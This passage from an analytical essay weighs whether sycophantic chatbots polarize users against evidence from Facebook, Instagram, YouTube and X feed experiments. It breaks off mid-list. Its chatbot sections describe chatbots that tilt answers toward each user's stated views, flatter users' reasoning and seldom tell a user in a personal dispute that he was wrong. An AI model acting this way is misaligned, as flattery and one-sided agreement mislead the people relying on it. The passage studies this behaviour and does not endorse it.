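The averaging accounts for much of this result, because it brings users who receive the same reply closer together, however extreme the reply is. If *x* is the user's position and *m* is the chatbot's, the user's new position is 0.8*x* + 0.2*m*. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), suppose the chatbot answers everyone at 4. A user at 0 moves to 0.8 and a user at 10 moves to 8.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. If the chatbot instead answers everyone at 10, the first user moves to 2 and the second stays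 at 10, so the gap still shrinks to 8.

A chatbot that adapts to its users could weaken this effect. But even if it repeated each user's exact position, the gap would stay at 10. The gap can grow only if the chatbot's replies to the two users are further apart than the users themselves. Under this formula, therefore, agreement alone never polarizes anyone. The formula also has no term for certainty, so it leaves out the route to extremity that Sunstein described.

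Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd, objected first to the 20 percent weight. Burn-Murdoch had cited a study of AI persuasion in *Science*, but the chatbots in that study were instructed to persuade people. Rosen-Birch argued that the results do not show how far an ordinary chatbot would move a person toward its own apparent views, or that every user can be persuaded. He also doubted that one language model's response to another is a good guide to how people respond, especially since models tend toward agreement.

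With a weight of 5 percent instead of 20, the chatbots would still move simulated users in the same direction, but only a quarter as far. The doubt about simulated users is more serious than the objection to the weight, because a real partisan might ignore a moderate reply or argue with it.

Rosen-Birch overstated his last objection, that the column ignored sycophancy. Burn-Murdoch wrote that the pattern held after he allowed for chatbots' sycophantic tendencies, and that conversations still drew hardline partisans away from extreme beliefs when the chatbot knew their politics. That claim is about the positions the chatbots took in their replies, which a simulation can measure much better than changes in people's opinions.

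A chatbot can be both sycophantic and moderate. Suppose that on Ruth's seven-point scale for the rent cap, a chatbot answers at 4 when someone states no opinion, at 5 when a voter is at 7, and at 3 when a voter is at 1. It is sycophantic because it shifts its answer toward each voter's view, yet both voters get a reply more moderate than their own view. If it also tells each of them that they have clearly thought hard about housing, it flatters them without changing the content of its answer.

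The chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned toward its users, but more than a third of its arguments went against them, and talking to it brought people's choices slightly closer together on average. A model can be moderate on average and still give one-sided answers on particular issues, if it takes a left-wing line on some and a right-wing line on others. Personal disputes, such as a quarrel between two sisters, also have no political center or body of experts to draw the chatbot away from the user's side, and it usually hears from only one of the people involved.

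### Chatbot exposure and feed exposure

Chatbots themselves seem to adapt to the user more than Facebook's ranking did. In the 2015 study, ranking lowered the share of cross-cutting news by less than one percentage point, while a user's stated leaning changed the chance that a chatbot would give a particular argument by about 14 points. These figures measure different things, so their ratio means little. But most of the one-sidedness on Facebook came from people's friends and clicks, whereas the chatbot's appeared in its first reply to a standard message.

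Chatbot users also encounter more opposing views within each exchange. In the decision experiment, 38 percent of the baseline chatbot's arguments opposed the user, whereas about 15 percent of the median Facebook feed came from cross-cutting sources. If Ruth asks about the rent cap, the chatbot may praise her reasoning and, in the same reply, mention the risk that landlords will build less, an argument her friends' posts might never contain.

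Chatbot users, however, encounter less political material than social media users. At the rate in Jain's study, a user sends between six and seven queries a day. If 2 in 100 of those queries contained a political opinion (an invented figure), the user would state about two political opinions in two weeks. A Facebook user who saw 200 posts a day in 2020 would have seen nearly 200 political posts in the same time. Each political reply from a chatbot would therefore need far more influence than a single political post to have the same total effect.

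The evidence for added agreement is strongest in personal disputes, where feeds have no real equivalent. A feed may show a man posts about selfish relatives, but it does not respond to his account of an argument with his sister by telling him he was right. Results from the advice questions suggest that a chatbot is much less likely than strangers on Reddit to tell him he was wrong.

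## The feed experiments that found little effect on polarization

A one-sided feed can polarize people only if what they see influences what they think, which is the second step of both forecasts. Surveys cannot show whether it does. People who read a lot of like-minded news tend to hold more polarized attitudes, but people with extreme views also seek out like-minded news, so the two would be correlated even if the news had no effect. An experiment avoids this problem by changing the feeds of people chosen at random and later comparing their attitudes with those of people whose feeds stayed the same.

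The largest set of such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the November 2020 US presidential election. Academics designed them with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics explained in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. Meta paid for the research, but the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. They registered their analysis plans before they had the data, so they could not choose their main outcomes after seeing which ones had changed.

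### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble forecast most directly. Facebook placed survey invitations at the top of users' feeds in August and September 2020, and 23,377 of the people who joined completed at least one survey after the election. The researchers randomly assigned participants, with equal probability, to a normal feed or an altered one, and did not tell them which they had. From September 24 to December 23, Facebook demoted every post in the altered feeds from friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's political leaning. The researchers used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people with nearly empty feeds.

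The table shows what an average participant saw. The daily numbers for cross-cutting and middle sources are calculated from the percentages.

| Source of the posts | Normal feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% (143 a day) | 36.2% (92 a day) |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% (about 55 a day) | 27.9% (about 71 a day) |
| Neither | 25.6% (about 68 a day) | 35.9% (about 92 a day) |
| All posts | 267 a day | 255 a day |

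When the experiment showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, most of the replacements came from people and pages near the political middle, and fewer came from the other side. Facebook filled the feed mainly from accounts people already followed, and few of those leaned the opposite way.

In the altered feed, uncivil posts also fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw, and posts from sources that Facebook had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 percent. If insults or false stories cause polarization, we would expect these changes to reduce it too.

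People in the altered group saw fewer like-minded posts, so they clicked on, liked and shared fewer in total, but they were more likely to respond to each one they saw. The rate of commenting and resharing rose by 0.13 SD, and the rate of clicks and reactions by 0.04 SD. Total engagement with cross-cutting posts rose, but people responded to a slightly smaller share of the ones they saw. Nyhan and colleagues concluded that changing the algorithm cannot fully counteract people's tendency to seek out agreeable content. The response rate to like-minded posts may also have risen because the ones that stayed in the feed despite the demotion were those Facebook's software predicted people would like most.

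The researchers measured attitudes in November and December, while the feeds were still altered. Two of their eight main measures were affective polarization and ideological extremity. Three others were how closely people's positions on issues, their opinions of social groups, and their votes and candidate ratings followed their ideology. The last three were people's views on whether there had been misconduct in the election, how well the electoral system worked, and whether politicians should respect its norms.

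Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for votes and candidate ratings, was 0.056 SD, in the opposite direction to the filter bubble forecast. People who saw fewer like-minded posts had candidate preferences that matched their ideology slightly more closely. Testing several outcomes makes a chance finding more likely, and after the researchers corrected for this, the difference was not statistically significant.

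Nyhan and colleagues also tested whether some groups responded differently, such as people with strong ideologies, people who knew little about politics, and people whose feeds had been especially one-sided. None of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction. Participants also did not appear to replace the lost posts elsewhere. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.07 SD in self-reported use of like-minded media outside Facebook.

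### How much political agreement the experiment removed

The experiment cut like-minded posts by a third, or 17.5 of every 100 posts in the feed, but few of the lost posts were about politics. If about 7 percent of them were political, the same share as in the median user's whole feed, the experiment removed roughly 1.2 like-minded political posts (17.5 × 0.07) from every 100 posts a person saw.

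On the same assumption, the average participant went from about ten like-minded political posts a day to about six, and saw roughly one more political post a day from the other side. The true numbers may be higher, because people who joined the 2020 experiments saw more politics than the typical user. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics put political content at 13.5 percent of the average participant's Facebook feed in the chronological-feed experiment, which would double the estimate to a little over two posts in a hundred. Over the 91 days, participants would have missed roughly 300 to 650 like-minded political posts and still seen more than they missed.

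This calculation rests on the assumption that political posts are what polarize people. Nyhan and colleagues demoted all posts from like-minded sources because the nonpolitical ones might polarize people too. If they do, the treatment was much larger, about 51 posts a day, and it still had no measurable effect. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that exposure to like-minded people is polarizing than against the idea that exposure to like-minded political argument is.

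### Chronological feeds, reshares and political ads

Pariser blamed the algorithm, and the most direct test of his view is to switch it off. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, for three months, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave a random set of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first.

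Participants lost interest in the chronological feed. Those who had it spent about a fifth less time on the platforms each day than those with the usual ranking. They still spent 37 percent more time than the average US user, compared with 73 percent more for those with the usual ranking. According to Savchuk (2023), in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, an article from Stanford's business school, participants with the chronological feed spent more time on sites such as TikTok, YouTube and Reddit instead.

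More of what participants saw on Facebook came from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and the share of uncivil posts fell by 43 percent. But the share of political content rose by 15 percent, and the share from untrustworthy sources rose by 69 percent, from 2.6 percent of the feed to about 4.4 percent. Affective polarization, polarization on issues, and political knowledge did not change significantly.

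Some of these changes might reduce polarization and others might increase it, so they could have canceled out. The experiment is good evidence that Facebook's ranking as a whole did not polarize people much more over three months than a chronological feed would have. It is weaker evidence about agreeable content in particular, because the chronological feed changed so much else.

The same three researchers led an experiment that removed reshared posts from randomly selected Facebook users' feeds. Most political news on Facebook reaches users through reshares. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics reported that the change cut political content by nearly 20 percent, political news by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources by about 31 percent. Participants also clicked less on posts from partisan news sources. Their polarization did not change significantly, but they knew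 less about the news.

Participants had evidently been learning about current events from reshared posts, because they learned less when the posts disappeared. The researchers would not have found this effect if participants had barely looked at their feeds or had answered the surveys carelessly, so those problems probably do not explain why polarization changed so little. Guess pointed out that reshares carry more content from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. A feed can thus inform people about events without noticeably changing how they feel about the parties.

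Political ads are a different kind of agreeable content that campaigns pay to place. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the six weeks before the vote. Most ads about the presidential race targeted the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so the experiment mainly removed messages from the side people already favored.

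The researchers detected no effect on polarization, political knowledge, turnout, opinions of the candidates, or participation (including donations). They also found none among Democrats or Republicans separately. But an effect too small to detect can still be worth paying for. A research brief on the study from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, reported that $1,000 of extra spending brought a party at most 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed home. Earlier research had estimated that television ads produce 6 votes for the same money. The experiment therefore rules out the much larger effects that many commentators attributed to Facebook ads, but not the possibility that they work as well as television ads.

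### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

All these experiments left participants with a working feed and most of its political content. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) instead paid people to deactivate their accounts. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27 percent received $150 to deactivate for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to deactivate for one week, so both groups experienced quitting and the comparison covered the five weeks when only the first group was away.

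The payment reduced the share of people using the platform on a given day by about 83 percent, but some in the first group still logged in. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of staying away completely, essentially by dividing the difference between the groups by the reduction in use. If the groups differed by 0.026 SD, for example, the estimate would be 0.026 / 0.83, or 0.031 SD.

Deactivating Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.062 to just below zero. The estimated reduction for Instagram was 0.030 SD, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.003. The Facebook result was barely significant on its own and not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes. Deactivating either platform did not significantly change polarization on issues such as immigration and policing, and the researchers could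 rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD.

Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization among Americans has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. If the estimate is right, five weeks without Facebook would have undone about a year and a half of that growth, or about three years at the far end of the interval. As the researchers say, this is small compared with a rise of more than 40 years. It is less obviously small for five weeks off Facebook, although nobody knows whether a longer absence would have had a larger effect.

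Leaving Facebook had larger effects on other outcomes. People who left scored 0.098 SD lower on a test of telling real news events from invented ones. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.54 SD higher on it than people without a degree. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a report on a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, also found that deactivation lowered news knowledge. In the American experiment, people who left Facebook may have become slightly better at recognizing misinformation, but that result was not significant after correction. They were also less politically active, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online.

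Deactivating Facebook removed far more political content than the experiment with like-minded sources did, so the small change to people's feeds in that experiment cannot be the only reason for its null result. But deactivation also removed posts that users would have disagreed with. If like-minded posts increase polarization and opposing posts reduce it, or the other way round, removing both could leave polarization roughly unchanged.

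People who left Facebook in the last weeks of a presidential campaign still heard about politics elsewhere. Participants whose phones the researchers tracked had been spending about 43 minutes a day on the app, and after they left, about a quarter of that time went to other social media and news apps. People in the control group reported getting political information from other sources, such as television, radio and friends, about 26 times a week, and those who had left Facebook reported only about one fewer.

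The results apply most directly to people willing to give up Facebook for six weeks for $150. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1 in 500 ended up in the main sample. The researchers weighted their data to match Facebook's users in race, party, education and activity, but weighting cannot correct for traits nobody measured. People who would refuse the offer may be the ones Facebook affects most.

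### More partisan recommendations on YouTube

The Facebook experiment reduced how much content people saw from like-minded sources, partly because the researchers thought it would be unethical to increase it. The forecast for sycophantic AI concerns an increase in agreement, which may not have the opposite effect of a decrease. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an increase by building a website that looked and worked like YouTube. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments between 2021 and 2024.

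In the first three experiments, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage. Liberals and conservatives started with one that matched their views, while moderates got a liberal or conservative one at random. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Two of the four recommendations leaned the same way as the video just watched for one group, and three of the four did for the other, with the rest leaning the opposite way. The videos and recommendations came from YouTube, but the researchers controlled the mix. Participants could skip ahead after 30 seconds, and sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

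The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than they did with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. If people had picked at random, the slanted mix would have shifted their choices by about 12 points. In both groups, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side about 4 or 5 points more often than they would have at random, so selective exposure was modest.

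Opinions on the issue moved much less. The researchers measured them with a series of survey questions, averaged into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most effects of the slanted recommendations were indistinguishable from zero. In the experiment on gun control, the confidence interval for conservatives reached no higher than 0.04. An effect that large would mean that 16 percent of them moved one step to the right on the five-point scale for every question.

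There were two exceptions, both in the third experiment, which concerned the minimum wage and had the largest sample. Slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on the scale, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. These shifts are in the direction the forecast predicts, but they did not appear in the second experiment, which covered the same issue with people from a different recruitment service. They may therefore depend on who took part or be due to chance. It is fair to call the effects "limited," as the paper's title does, but "no effects" would go too far.

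Moderates, who did not already have a clear position, were easier to influence through the first video. When recommendations were slanted, moderates who began with a conservative video went on to watch far fewer liberal videos than those who began with a liberal one, and ended up with slightly more conservative opinions. When recommendations were balanced, the first video made no discernible difference. The researchers could therefore detect a change in opinion after a single session.

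The fourth experiment addressed the fear that YouTube feeds viewers ever more extreme material. The researchers showed 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Increasing the extremity had no detectable effect. Moderates again shifted modestly toward the side they had watched.

A 23-minute session is long for this kind of research, though it cannot reproduce years of viewing. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, yet many of those experiments did change opinions. One difference is that such experiments usually make everyone watch the same persuasive message, including people who would never have chosen it. When people choose for themselves, fewer of them watch the opposing material that might change their minds.

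The recommendations on the imitation site also did not adapt to each viewer's history, as YouTube's can. For *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) had 2,142 frequent users install a browser extension on their own accounts for a month. For one group, after a week of recording, the extension spent two weeks playing videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab, so that YouTube would register an interest in such news. These users then received and watched more news, and their recommendations became less one-sided, especially for conservatives. The change lasted after the intervention ended, but affective polarization and the other attitudes the researchers measured did not change. Like the Facebook experiment, this one made people's information more balanced, so it cannot show what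 more one-sided information would have done over the same month.

### What the null results establish

Modest changes in how agreeable a feed is, over weeks or months, do not measurably change the attitudes of established partisans. This does not show that filter bubbles are harmless. Some researchers dispute how far the 2020 results support even the narrower conclusion, and later experiments on X did change some attitudes.

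Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects on affective polarization larger than about 0.1 SD, which is almost five years of growth at the average rate since 1978. They can therefore reject the claim that like-minded posts on Facebook were a main cause of the hostility between the parties in the autumn of 2020, at least in the sense that removing a third of those posts would have noticeably reduced it, but they cannot rule out a small contribution.

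The experiments asked people how they felt about the parties, what they thought about issues and how they voted. The main measures did not include how certain people were of their opinions, which is central to the forecast about chatbots, so the experiments could have missed people who became less sure of their opinions without changing them.

Researchers have offered two main explanations for why attitudes hardly moved, with different implications for chatbots. The first is that "attitudes are very sticky", as Neil Malhotra, one of the academics who led the work on chronological feeds and reshares, told Savchuk. By the autumn of 2020, most Americans had held an opinion of Donald Trump for years, and a few hundred posts were unlikely to change it. If this is the reason, a chatbot that agrees with people about national politics should also have little effect on their attitudes. But the explanation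 applies poorly to opinions people have only just formed, such as a man's view of who was to blame for last night's argument with his sister.

The other explanation is that the experiments changed too little of what people heard. Nyhan and colleagues point out that political content is a small part of Facebook and that Facebook is a small part of most people's information. A chatbot's answer about a private quarrel may be a much larger part of what its user hears on the subject, because few other people know about the quarrel. If this explanation is right, the null results offer little reassurance about such conversations.

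## Feed experiments that did change attitudes, and what the null results leave open

Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have changed people's attitudes where the Facebook experiments did not. One switched the feed algorithm on for some users as well as off for others. Another changed how much political hostility people saw, regardless of how much of their feed came from their own side. Both research teams worked without X's help and so avoided some of the criticism that the Meta collaboration later received.

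### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic "For you" tab reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

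Before the experiment, 3,759 participants had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, and 1,206 had been using the chronological one. The researchers analyzed these groups separately. In the first group, they measured the effect of removing the algorithm by comparing people who kept it with people who were switched to the chronological feed, as in the Facebook study of chronological feeds. The second group let them measure the effect of adding the algorithm, which the Facebook study did not test.

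Switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. On an index of all the questions about policy priorities and current news, people who switched ended up 0.12 SD more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). About 25 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed, and 41 percent lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 percent.

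Removing the algorithm did not move opinions back. The estimated change was 0.02 SD, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 implied by the p-value. A full reversal would have been −0.12, so the sample was large enough to detect one. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. In a summary from Hodler's university, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St. Gallen, 2026), the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer.

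### Why removing the algorithm did not undo its effect

Gauthier and colleagues also paid participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then labeled the posts.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
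| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm cut the share of posts from news outlets by more than half and showed people more posts from activists and entertainers. It also showed them somewhat more conservative posts, but liberal posts were still more common in this sample, which had about twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

Some users then followed the accounts they had discovered this way. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for accounts belonging to conservative activists. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not change whom they followed.

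Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts when she first turns on the algorithm. Over the summer, it shows her ten activists she likes, and she follows them. When she returns to the chronological feed in September, she still sees the activists' posts, and if they post a lot, those posts make up much more than a tenth of her feed. If researchers had studied only her return to the chronological feed, they might have concluded that the algorithm had no effect on her.

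The saved posts support this explanation. After seven weeks, Gauthier and colleagues compared participants' chronological feeds, including those of people who had been using the algorithmic feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm. However, only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and perhaps 150 of them had started on the chronological feed. The researchers also didn't vary which accounts people followed, so they can't tell whether the newly followed accounts or the algorithm's own selections changed people's opinions.

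Adding and removing the algorithm might also have had different effects because the two groups contained different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who seek out a feed setting may differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they like control. Many of the people who had chosen the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016, so the experiment measured a return to the algorithm for some people and a first encounter for others.

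### What the X result means for the Facebook experiments

The result shows that a feed algorithm can influence opinions, but it only weakly supports the filter bubble forecast. A filter bubble would have hidden conservative posts from Democrats, but X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4 to 9.3 percent. Among Republicans and Independents, the share rose from 52.4 to 54.2 percent. The algorithm favored each user's own side only for posts by activists.

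Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted whatever attracted engagement, which on X in 2023 happened to be conservative content. The same kind of ranking could move people the other way on another platform or in another country.

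Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and Independents, and barely changed among Democrats. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the algorithm widened the gap on these issues by moving one side, and people responded most to posts they were already inclined to agree with. That would be closer to what Sunstein feared, though hostility between the parties did not increase.

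The experiment also changes how to read the Facebook results. A null result from removing a system does not show that introducing it had no effect. The people who received chronological Facebook feeds in 2020 had typically used the ranked feed for years, and they kept the friends, pages and groups they had added in that time. In his letter to *Science*, Messing raised the related possibility that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups may themselves polarize users' networks. The experiment that reduced like-minded posts has the same limitation. Nobody has shown that Facebook's algorithm had such a lasting effect, but the 2020 experiments could not have ruled it out.

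The effect on X was about the size of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could exclude, 0.12 SD, so their experiment could have missed an effect half as large. Their measures were also poorly suited to detecting such an effect. If a feed moves everyone to the right, conservatives become more extreme and liberals less so, and average extremity may stay the same. Both studies also measured affective polarization, and neither found an effect on it.

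The estimate of 0.12 SD may be too high. An anonymous referee who reviewed the plan for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026) wrote that experiments with feed algorithms usually change attitudes by much less than 0.10 SD. The referee's example of a relatively large effect was a change in affective polarization of 0.03 to 0.06 SD in a study of 17,635 people. The switch-on result on X came from 1,206 people, and a small study is more likely to reach statistical significance when chance has inflated its estimate. An effect near 0.04 SD, the bottom of the interval, would still be evidence of influence.

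### Moving hostile posts up or down

The other experiment on X did change feelings toward the opposing party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues described it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) and published it in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They recruited Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed the study. A browser extension intercepted each person's algorithmic feed, had a language model score the political posts, and rearranged them.

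The model checked each post for eight things, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence, opposition to working across party lines, and biased judgments of politically charged facts. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Before the researchers changed anything, about a tenth of the posts participants saw met this standard.

The study lasted ten days, but the extension altered feeds only for the last seven. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced participants' exposure to them by 91 percent compared with the control group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, typically about five a day.

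Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). On the day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Each result was barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval that came within 0.2 degrees of zero. The results are more convincing together because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes with about three years of growth in US affective polarization. However, the final survey did not ask how people felt about their own party, so the study measured only half of affective polarization.

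The extra hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, by 4 to 5 points out of 100. The survey the next day found no significant difference in emotions. The researchers did not test how long the change in feelings toward the other party lasted.

Five extra posts a day for a week had a measurable effect on X, while seeing about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day for three months on Facebook did not. The most likely reason is that the X experiment selected posts for hostility, whereas the Facebook experiment selected them for agreement and reduced uncivil posts by only about a tenth. A post from a like-minded friend may have nothing to do with politics, such as a photo of a dog, while a hostile post portrays people in the other party as dangerous.

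The comparison is weakened by differences in platforms, elections and definitions of hostility. The chronological Facebook feed also cut uncivil posts sharply without changing polarization, though its other changes may have offset the benefit. The hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues added agreed with the reader, so the experiment did not separate hostility from agreement. Separating them would require another group that received extra civil posts from their own side. It is reasonable to think that hostility caused the effect, but nobody has tested this directly.

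A feed ranked for engagement may supply that ingredient without anyone intending it. Brady's experiment ran during the eight weeks around the 2024 election on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own ranking algorithms. Northwestern University (2026) reported that engagement-based ranking amplified toxic and morally charged political posts. On X, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts. But political posts overall attracted more engagement than nonpolitical ones, so ranking by engagement would promote political posts, including the hostile ones.

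### A longer experiment on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar browser extension for much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used Facebook, X and Reddit with either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings. Across the five rankings combined, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.03 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. News knowledge, well-being and support for partisan violence did not change detectably.

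Two of the rankings significantly reduced polarization on their own. One moved constructive posts up the feed and insulting or outraged posts down, and the other added stories from credible news outlets with a range of political leanings. Replacing political posts with ones that should appeal to both parties had no significant effect by itself, and neither did adding posts that defied party stereotypes. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each ranking was tested on only about 1,300 to 1,450 people.

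The results suggest that feeds can slightly change how people feel about the parties for longer than a week. Six months of altered feeds had about the same effect as seven days in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw normal feeds on their phones. Many participants also dropped out of the surveys, and the last one received 3,739 responses, but Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed.

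### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Meta changed Facebook's algorithm while the 2020 experiments were running. It had prepared emergency "break-glass" measures for the election, which *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Tech Policy Press) describes as efforts to slow viral content and moderate inflammatory posts more heavily. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) counted 63 such changes to the news feed. Guess and colleagues reported none of them in their paper on chronological feeds.

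The objection is that the comparison group kept Facebook's ranked feed, and for much of the experiment Facebook was not using its usual ranking. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on news links and estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after November 3, 2020. The experiment ended on December 23, so 50 of its 91 days came after November 3.

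Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up 2.6 percent of the ranked feed, about 41 percent less than in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 percent throughout, the share without them would have been about 3.4 percent (2.6 / 0.76), or about 22 percent less than in the chronological feed. This estimate probably overstates the correction, because the measures did not cover the whole period and the critics defined untrustworthy content differently. Even so, a reader of the original paper could easily conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm filtered out more misinformation than it did.

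The original authors replied with their own letter in *Science*, Courthouse News reported. Their paper had already acknowledged that the results might differ under another ranking system. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The editors considered the problem serious enough to write an editorial about it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

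The critique is less informative about polarization than about misinformation, because Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes and raised only the possibility that the changes had affected other results. But if Facebook's ordinary ranking does polarize people, the emergency measures may have made it less polarizing during the study. The critique was not about the experiment on like-minded sources, where both groups had ranked feeds and presumably the same emergency measures. A difference between those groups would still be due to the like-minded posts, but the result may apply only to Facebook with those measures in place.

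A wider complaint concerns Meta's role. Meta paid for the work, and University College Dublin noted that 12 of the chronological-feed paper's co-authors came from the company. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of such collaborations, argues that research is harder to replicate when academics depend on a platform's own classifiers and categories. The experiment on like-minded sources, for example, relied on Facebook's estimate of each user's politics.

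Independence from the platform also has drawbacks. Gauthier and colleagues could check who stayed on their assigned feed only among participants who installed the extension, and had to trust everyone else's answers. X could also have changed its algorithm that summer without the researchers knowing.

### What changing individual feeds cannot show

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few people on a platform that otherwise stayed the same. The experiment on like-minded sources included about 1 in 10,000 of Facebook's American users, and only half of those participants received an altered feed. Their friends still saw and shared posts from the normal feed, and politicians and publishers still wrote for the normal algorithm.

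If Facebook had made American politics more hostile, for example by rewarding candidates for insulting each other, people in both groups would have seen the insults on television and heard them from relatives. An experiment measures the difference between its groups, so it would have missed this effect. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because people who write posts would then have a reason to write differently. This is plausible but untested.

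Slow effects are also hard to detect. At the estimated average growth of 0.021 SD a year, affective polarization rises by about 0.005 SD in three months. Even if Facebook caused all of that growth, preventing it for three months would have made a difference far too small for any of these studies to detect. But over 20 years, the same growth would add up to about 0.4 SD.

The 2020 experiments may also have found no effect partly because they ran in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when people were hearing about the candidates everywhere. The switch-on experiment on X took place more than a year before an election, and its questions covered events still in the news. But feelings about the parties can still change during a campaign, as Piccardi and colleagues showed.

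### How far the null results apply to chatbots

The null results are evidence that:

- A chatbot's agreement will not have a large effect on established partisans' feelings about the parties within a few months, provided that it works on people as a feed's does.
- Agreement alone is a weak cause of dislike for the other party. A chatbot that praises a user's reasoning about taxes lacks the hostility that probably mattered on X, while one that joins in the user's contempt for the other party does not.

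They are not evidence that:

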